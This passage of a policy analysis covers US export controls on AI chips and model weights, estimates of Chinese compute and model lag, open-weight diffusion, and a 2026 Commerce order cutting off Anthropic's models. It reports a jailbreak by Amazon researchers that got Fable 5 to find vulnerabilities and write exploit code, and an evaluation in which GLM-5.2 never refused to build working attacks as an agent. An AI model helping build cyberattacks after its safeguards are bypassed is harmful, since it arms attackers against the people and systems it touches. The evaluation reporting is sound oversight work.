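A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license, provided the supplier files regular reports.

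The exemption for American companies does not cover § 744.24. An American cloud company could therefore import chips into Malaysia for its local customers without a license, but its supplier would need a license if it knew the company would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to a customer in Shanghai.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, require more licenses or put companies on the Entity List. These penalties go further than anything CoCom could do to a member that failed to enforce its rules, but the United States would have to be willing to use them against countries it wants as partners.

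The rule also requires chip factories to meet stricter tests before they can treat some advanced chips as uncontrolled, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made abroad. It formally repeals most of BIS's Diffusion Rule, including the classification for model weights.

### How many chips fit under the limit

The number of chips that a Chinese customer can rent depends on the model. These figures use the processing speeds that Nvidia publishes, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations:

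| Nvidia chip | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | TPP per chip | Most chips within 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

The B300 rates so highly because Nvidia designed it to be especially fast with four-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many models. A data center that replaced its H100s with B300s would reach the limit with about a quarter as many chips.

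The limit is looser than some earlier ones. The Diffusion Rule would have required advance notice to BIS for certain shipments at 3,200,000 TPP, according to JD Supra. That is about 200 H100s.

The firm in Shenzhen would be far below the limit. A typical server with eight H100s provides about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the threshold. The firm could rent a whole server for its freight agent, and the data center could rent one to each of more than 90 similar customers without reaching the threshold, even if BIS counted them all together. BIS might not combine them, because its explanation of the rule refers to access for "an entity".

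### How many agents they could run

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published unusually detailed figures for its own service, which allow a rough estimate of how much text the 758 chips that fit under the limit could handle. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as H100s. Its models processed 608 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of input and generated 168 billion tokens of output. At the same rate per chip, 758 chips could process about 254 billion input tokens a day and generate about 70 billion output tokens.

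Suppose an agent takes one step every 12 seconds. At each step, its framework sends the model 20,000 tokens of instructions and conversation, and the model generates 300. In a day of continuous work, the agent would send 144 million tokens and receive about 2 million. The chips could generate enough output for more than 30,000 such agents but process enough input for only about 1,800, so input processing sets the limit. If an average task took 50 steps, or ten minutes, 1,800 agents could complete roughly 250,000 tasks a day.

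The true number could be several times higher or lower. Agents resend mostly the same conversation at every step, so a service can save work by storing and reusing its earlier calculations. DeepSeek did this for 56% of the tokens its models read, and a service built for agents might do it for more. But a larger model or a longer conversation would take more computing power. The choice of chip also matters, because 200 B300s have the same total TPP as 758 H100s but about a third less total memory speed.

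Even the low end of this range would be enough for most companies. A few hundred agents working day and night could compare freight prices, answer customers' emails and test software for a business with thousands of employees.

### Why the limit affects training more than agents

BIS says it wants to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, although it also mentions running them. Training and running a model use chips very differently. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that work on one set of weights and constantly exchange results, so companies put them in the same place. In 2024 xAI built a data center in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, whose combined computing power is about 130 times BIS's limit.

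A smaller training run would still fit within the limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of H800 time. On 758 chips that would take about five months, assuming they worked as efficiently as the 2,048 DeepSeek used. But V3 is now two years old, and leading models need much more computing power, so the limit makes it hard to train a competitive model at a single site abroad.

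The work of running agents is easy to split among data centers because each request to a model is independent, so any server with a copy of the weights can handle it. Companies with separate needs can also rent from separate data centers. A limit on the size of each installation therefore does little to restrict the total number of agents that Chinese companies run abroad.

Large providers with millions of users are the companies most likely to exceed the limit by running models. DeepSeek's service used nearly 29 million TPP in February 2025, more than twice the limit, so it would have needed a licensed data center if it had rented that much at one site abroad. If such providers had to ration their service or raise prices, smaller companies that buy from them would be affected, but a firm running its own open-weight model on a few rented chips would not.

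### Objections to the new rule

Many data center operators signed contracts with Chinese customers while BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions still applied. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements significant but contestable. An operator that relied on the old opinions now has to decide whether to apply for a license, and whether doing so would draw attention to past business that BIS might question.

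Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (August 2026) describes BIS's licensing backlog as the longest in more than 30 years. The five new countries will bring more applications. If BIS can't process them by the deadline, a data center could lose customers or shipments even though BIS would eventually have approved its license.

Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the rules could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It also began talks with American officials about the details of the rules.

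The way the government wrote the rule has also drawn criticism. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he or she had never seen this happen before. The outside drafting might explain why some provisions surprised companies that follow BIS closely, though it does not show that the provisions are wrong.

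Chipmakers also object more broadly that export controls help their Chinese competitors. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure because they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. This argument is less persuasive for rented chips than for direct sales. Chinese officials already had strong reasons to support domestic chipmakers, and continued access to Nvidia's chips abroad would not remove those reasons. But a Chinese company that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips abroad will have one more reason to buy from Huawei.

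Supporters see the rule as closing an obvious gap. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as the end of a loophole that China had used for years. BIS similarly argues that the rules for remote access should match those for physical shipments. If sending 10,000 chips to Shanghai threatens American security, letting a Shanghai company use the same chips in Johor presumably does too.

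The government's policy on shipments weakens that argument. Moolenaar said that America's most advanced chips were not for sale to its main enemy, which is true of Blackwell chips. But since January the government has been willing to consider selling H200s to buyers in China, where American inspectors have far less access than they do in Malaysia or Japan.

### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would still matter after the November rule because § 744.24 applies only when a chip changes hands or use. If a data center already serves a Chinese company, there may be no new transfer to license, and BIS could only threaten the operator's future chip supplies. The bill would let BIS regulate the continuing service directly.

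Other bills cover chip sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, shortly after the government relaxed its policy on the H200. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law.

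The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way of checking their location and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved without permission. Any of these bills that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### Checking where a chip is

BIS usually relies on paperwork or occasional visits to learn where an exported chip is. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study for IAPS, Brass and Aarne (2024) propose checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the time this takes limits how far the chip can be from the server.

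Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply two milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 200 kilometers away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the border, could easily reply in that time. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds.

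The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem closer, so the test is well suited to confirming that a chip is where its owner claims. Busy networks can also slow the reply, so the server would repeat the test and use the fastest result. The main weakness is that someone could copy the secret key out of the chip, which would let another device in Johor answer in the chip's place.

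The test doesn't need satellite positioning, and Brass and Aarne think a software update could let some existing chips support it. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help customers track the location of their chips. A smuggler would have no reason to turn it on. A mandatory system would work better, because a chip that stopped responding would be a warning sign.

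Nvidia has opposed building remote shutdown switches into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A chip's location can be checked without such a switch, but foreign customers may not believe that the switch is absent. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip and cited American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back doors.

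Location checks would be most useful against smuggling. Daily checks on the servers in the New York case might have shown investigators within hours that the servers had left Southeast Asia. The checks would reveal much less about subsidiaries and nothing about remote customers. A chip that the Shenzhen firm rents in Malaysia would pass every check because it is at the data center's declared location.

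## What chip controls have slowed, and what open-weight models spread anyway

Chinese AI developers have far less computing power than American ones, but their best models are only months behind. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Epoch AI also found, using an index that combines many tests, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. These figures alone can't show whether the chip controls have failed or whether Chinese models would have caught up by now without them.

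### Computing power and chip production

Epoch estimated each country's share from customs records and data on domestic chip production. The estimate includes chips that China makes itself, but it counts chips by location and doesn't show who rents them.

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are slower, its output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch estimated how many chips Huawei could make with its memory supply, then converted each type to H100s by its total processing performance (TPP). Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the gap in practice is probably larger.

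Memory is Huawei's main bottleneck. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory that Chinese factories can already make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on high-bandwidth memory from Samsung that Huawei stockpiled before the end of 2024, or on memory smuggled in 2025. Chinese factories can supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips, and Epoch attributes the remaining 80,000 to more recent smuggling. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

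Single data centers also differ greatly in size. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, which is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment and company disclosures.

Estimates of smuggled and rented chips are much less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts at between 670,000 and 9 million H100s. The upper figure is a ceiling based on what cloud companies might have left after serving American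 AI developers, and it is more than four times the computing power inside China. If the true figure is even at the midpoint of that range, Chinese developers have been using more computing power abroad than at home.

### How far behind Chinese models are

On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched a model called Kimi K3, and eleven days later it published the weights. Analysts had not expected such a strong Chinese model until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). K3 ranked first for writing the visible part of websites, based on people's comparisons of the results. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved only about 39% of the problems in a very hard mathematics test on which some American models scored close to 90%. Moonshot ranked K3 behind Anthropic's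 Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

For agents, tests of long, multi-step tasks are more informative. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released a month earlier, reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

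The agencies also tested whether models could turn known flaws in a web browser into working attacks. The most serious result, running arbitrary code, was achieved by the best American models in an average of 20 of the 41 cases and by K3 in none.

Both of these tests concern cyberattacks, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes a private test of ordinary programming, in which models rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of the hidden checks, compared with 60.7% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, Opus 4.8 87.1% and GPT-5.5 81%. GLM-5.2 trailed by much more on the private test, perhaps because developers can train their models on public problems or similar ones.

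Researchers usually convert such scores into time by finding an older American model with equal scores. CAISI used this method to place GLM-5.2 about six months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. About six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag for the best Chinese models, though it may be too low for tasks unlike the ones they trained on.

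A six-month gap is also a larger difference in capability than it used to be, because models are improving faster. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag was about equal to the difference in capability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

Newer Chinese models may have narrowed the gap further. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of agents on tax work, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 21.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 22%. K3 scored only 13.4%. However, Surge reportedly sells training material to Z.ai and Moonshot, so its test may resemble what their models were trained on.

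### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Within days of launching K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand, according to *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026).

The company also depends on overseas chips for training. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report that draws on The Information, says that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for K3's development. In November, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, would then arrive around mid-2027.

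This forecast comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, but November's remote-access rule restricts only large installations, and BIS may license some of those. Still, Moonshot probably needs a single installation far above the limit to train a model of K3's size. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company has stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule applies in Europe too, so moving there would help only if the new sites stayed below the limit, obtained licenses or escaped BIS's notice.

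Z.ai is less exposed because it has partly opened its own data center, which uses Chinese chips. Even so, it missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the company partly blamed American developers' safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's answers). The same person said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on a model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5.

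### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

Epoch's comparison of Chinese and American models begins in 2023, after the first chip controls of October 2022, so it has no data from before the controls. Even a longer series would mix the effects of the controls with those of several other changes.

Stockpiles and smuggling hide part of the controls' effect. Huawei built its leading chip of 2025 with processors from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, so its output that year was a poor measure of what Chinese factories could make alone. When its stock of those parts runs out, restrictions that are already two years old may reduce its production.

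Several factors could have improved Moonshot's K3 despite the chip controls. Moonshot rented Nvidia chips abroad, and its American rivals accuse it of distillation. Chinese developers also buy training material from American companies, including simulated workplaces in which agents practice real jobs. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites reports that the six leading Chinese developers spend more than $500 million a year on this material. Moonshot's technical report emphasizes a larger model, more efficient use of computing power, and practice on programming, search and agent tasks. Each of these factors would narrow the gap with American models while the chip controls widened it, and test scores reflect only the combined effect.

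Researchers also disagree about how much distillation contributes. GLM-5.3 beat K3 on many tests with about a quarter as many parameters, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that distillation is not the main explanation for such progress. If distillation had contributed nothing, better safeguards against it would hardly have slowed Z.ai. But distillation may save developers time and money without being what makes their models good.

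The delays of late 2026 are a poor test of the chip controls because American companies tightened their safeguards at about the same time. The remote-access rule can explain little of GLM-5.5's delay up to when Reuters reported it, since the rule had been in force for only a week and data centers with existing Chinese customers were still in their grace period. If K4 is late as well, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from lost chips and how much from lost training data.

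### The case for delay and the case for substitution

Supporters argue that chip controls work slowly. American and allied restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese factories from using the most advanced manufacturing processes. Epoch expects that through 2030, TSMC will fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips grows as Nvidia moves to newer processes that Huawei can't use. A restriction imposed in 2022 may therefore have a larger effect in 2027 than it did in its first year.

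CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion with assumptions more generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power would fall from about 4% of Nvidia's to 2%. In Epoch's model, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Critics of the controls can point to Huawei's AI chip revenue, which the company expects to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. Huawei can use the revenue to pay for better chips and software, and each developer that adapts its models to Huawei's chips makes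 those chips more useful to other developers.

DeepSeek is the best-known example. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's chips. Reuters later reported that Huawei's chips had done some of the training. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, and Huawei did not say which of them had used its chips. Adjusting a finished model takes far less computing power than the initial training, so Huawei's chips could have done a small share of the computation or a very large one.

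The evidence for delay is stronger, at least for chips. Huawei has replaced Nvidia as a supplier to many Chinese companies, but it provides far less computing power than Nvidia could have sold them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and buggy. Moonshot's search for chips in Europe fits that prediction.

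Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips may matter more later. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 but will have 11 times as much in 2028, because Chinese memory makers are expanding. It is hard to know how much of that expansion the controls caused, since China wanted its own chip industry before 2022.

Huawei's chips also come closer to Nvidia's for running agents than for training models, because memory speed matters more for running agents. Epoch expected Huawei's Ascend 950DT to enter mass production in the second half of 2026, and assumes a price of about $20,000, compared with about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar, although the B300 does more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar. A Chinese company could therefore run agents on Huawei's chips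 at a reasonable cost, if it could get enough of them.

### What happens when a developer releases the weights

Publishing K3's weights eased Moonshot's shortage because other companies could run the model on their own chips. It also meant Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model. UK AISI explains that a developer can monitor a hosted model, block abusive users or withdraw the model, but permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards.

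CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 shows how little the user of an open-weight model needs from its developer. The agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, an American website for sharing models, and ran them on rented Nvidia chips. It did not use Z.ai's own service or need an account there, so Z.ai could not have stopped the tests by closing one.

K3's license requires large companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but it exempts internal use, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The freight company in Shenzhen could therefore run K3 for its own agent without asking Moonshot. A company that broke the license might face a lawsuit, but its copy of the model would still work.

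The remaining obstacle is hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and the chips need additional memory for the conversations they are processing. A smaller model with 750 billion parameters, the approximate size of GLM-5.3, takes up 750 gigabytes at eight bits each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at that precision and found no significant loss of quality. The number of eight-chip servers needed depends on the chip:

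| Chip | Memory in eight chips | Servers for a 750-billion-parameter model | Servers for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 640 GB | 2 | 3 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,128 GB | 1 | 2 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,304 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,152 GB | 1 | 2 |

These estimates cover the hardware needed to hold the model and a modest number of conversations in memory. Serving thousands of people would take many more servers, and running K3 at eight bits would double the size of its weights. The Huawei figures assume 950DTs with 144 gigabytes of memory per chip, although Epoch expects most of those made this year to have 96.

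Eight B300s would cost about $320,000 at $40,000 each, not including the rest of the server. Renting is easier for a small company. A price index quoted by The Business Times put the rental price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November, so eight would cost about $58 an hour, or nearly $1,400 a day. Those eight chips would use only 4% of the computing power that a data center can provide to Chinese companies without a license under the November rule.

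Most of the remaining software is free. Moonshot recommends several open-source programs for running K3, including vLLM, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. The Shenzhen firm could connect K3 to OpenClaw and use MCP to reach its tools. Zheng and colleagues used a similar combination, OpenClaw with Z.ai's older GLM 5.1, in their programming tests.

No model provider can switch off such an agent. If the firm rents its chips, the data center can still end the contract, and the tool server in Singapore can refuse the agent's requests. If the firm runs the agent on its own server, the agent can keep working with files and programs on the firm's network even after everyone outside has cut it off. It would gradually fall behind newer agents, but comparing freight prices doesn't require the latest model.

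Chip controls have little effect on a model that is already public, but they still limit how many of these agents can run at once and may delay the next useful open-weight model.

### American moves against Chinese models

Chinese models also spread to the United States because anyone can download the weights, and they are often cheap. UK AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

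*哎呀，一般一般，全球第三* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 南风窗, recounts that hundreds of American companies protested in late July 2026 after reports that the US government was considering new restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed a letter against restrictions on open-weight models, but Anthropic had not signed by the end of July. Dagher wrote in September that the White House was considering banning businesses from using Chinese models, and that Congress had stepped up its investigations of American companies that use them.

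Chinese models raise at least two separate concerns. The first is that a hosted model receives its users' data, which is one reason Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek's app from state government devices in early 2025. That concern mostly disappears when an American company runs the weights on its own servers, but the second, how the model behaves, remains. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused to develop working attacks when it ran as an agent. A ban on business use would do little to prevent this misuse, because criminals could still download the model.

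A ban could still work against large American companies, which have auditors, government contracts and cloud providers that could stop offering the models. It would be much harder to enforce against a small company with one server, especially if the company had modified and renamed the model. A ban under the government's main sanctions law might also face a challenge under the Berman Amendment, which covers imports as well as exports of "informational materials." Whether model weights count as such materials is unsettled.

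Dagher instead proposes restricting sales of training material. He would extend a Justice Department rule that limits sales of Americans' personal data to China so that it also covers the practice environments and expert examples that American companies make for AI developers. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than controls on AI companies with millions of users, because four American companies hold more than three quarters of the market and sell to a few well-known customers. He would exempt anything available to the general public, partly to avoid the same legal problem. The rule might slow the next Chinese model, but it would not affect the copies of K3 that companies in both countries already have.

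## Controls on model weights and on access to hosted models

Moonshot gave up control of K3 when it published the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their best models only through hosted access, so the US government can try to restrict either copies of the weights or use of the running model. In January 2025 BIS put some model weights on the Commerce Control List but never enforced the control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models, but withdrew the order after 18 days.

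### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers have not published the weights. BIS considered weights the part of a model most worth guarding. A model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, but producing new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of training.

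The entry covered a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning counted towards the total, but collecting the training data did not. An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them would need nearly four months at full speed to reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3. Even if the chips had run at their top 8-bit speed throughout, that would come to about a fifth of the threshold.

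BIS used training computation as a proxy for a model's abilities and acknowledged that better measures might replace it. It did not control smaller models because copies of them already existed around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

Sending covered weights to any country required a license or an exception. BIS would generally refuse licenses for destinations outside a group of 18 partners that included Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in the United States or one of these partners could store weights in most other countries without a license if they met security requirements, but never in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Their foreign employees could also work with the weights without a license.

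A foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would have needed an American license to transfer the weights to China.

Published weights were exempt. A company could also modify an open-weight model without bringing it under the control if the extra training stayed within a limit of at least 2 × 10²⁵ operations. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open-weight models improved. If it had been in force in July 2026, the release of K3 would have allowed American developers to export any closed model that K3 outperformed on an aggregate of common tests.

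BIS put no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. BIS presented this as an advantage, because foreigners could benefit from the most advanced models without getting the weights.

### How the control ended

The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so 4E091 never had practical effect.

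GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, 2026, found that the rule was still legally in effect despite that announcement. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026. Two accounts date the rescission too early. Harvard Law Review's essay of June 2026 places it in May 2025, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, places it at President Trump's return to office, almost four months before that.

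### What can still reach weights

Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR. Because they have no entry of their own on the Commerce Control List, most presumably fall under EAR99, like a private agent framework. A developer could therefore send them to most commercial customers in China without a license, but would need one to send them to Huawei.

BIS can tighten these controls quickly by sending a developer an is-informed letter or adding a new entry to the control list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm analysis, suggests that BIS could first place certain models in 0Y521, a holding category on the list. Every developer could then at least see which abilities worried the government.

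### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government learned of their report. The administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

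On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

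For this purpose, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Anthropic could see a customer's billing address or network address, but neither shows whether someone living in Seattle is Canadian or American. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Within hours it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

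David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, and Rozenshtein summarizes that account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards, and that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and resorted to export controls only when the company refused.

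Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, said the technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any jailbreak. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can rule out every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

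Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot. The company had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, foreigners cut off by the order could still do everything in the report with a Chinese company's model. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so the government could reasonably worry that a broader jailbreak of Fable 5 would give the public Mythos 5's much stronger hacking abilities.

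Some observers suspected a different motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic when other American companies offered similar models.

### How access returned

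On June 26 Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, also to a short list of government-approved partners.

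Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the safer of Anthropic's two models. Mythos 5 was probably easier to release because it had a few known users, whereas Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised the government early access to important new models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. DW cites a letter in which Lutnick linked the withdrawal to such commitments.

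None of the measures Anthropic announced involved checking users' nationality. The government had used an export control to get changes in a product's safeguards and in how the company worked with officials.

The order shows how quickly a government can cut off a hosted model. Chip controls take years to have their full effect, and nobody can recall published weights, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in one evening. They could still switch to another model, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

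### Whether a prompt and an answer export anything

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce relied on the 2018 statute's section on interim controls for emerging technologies and on § 744.22(b) of the EAR. The second provision lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

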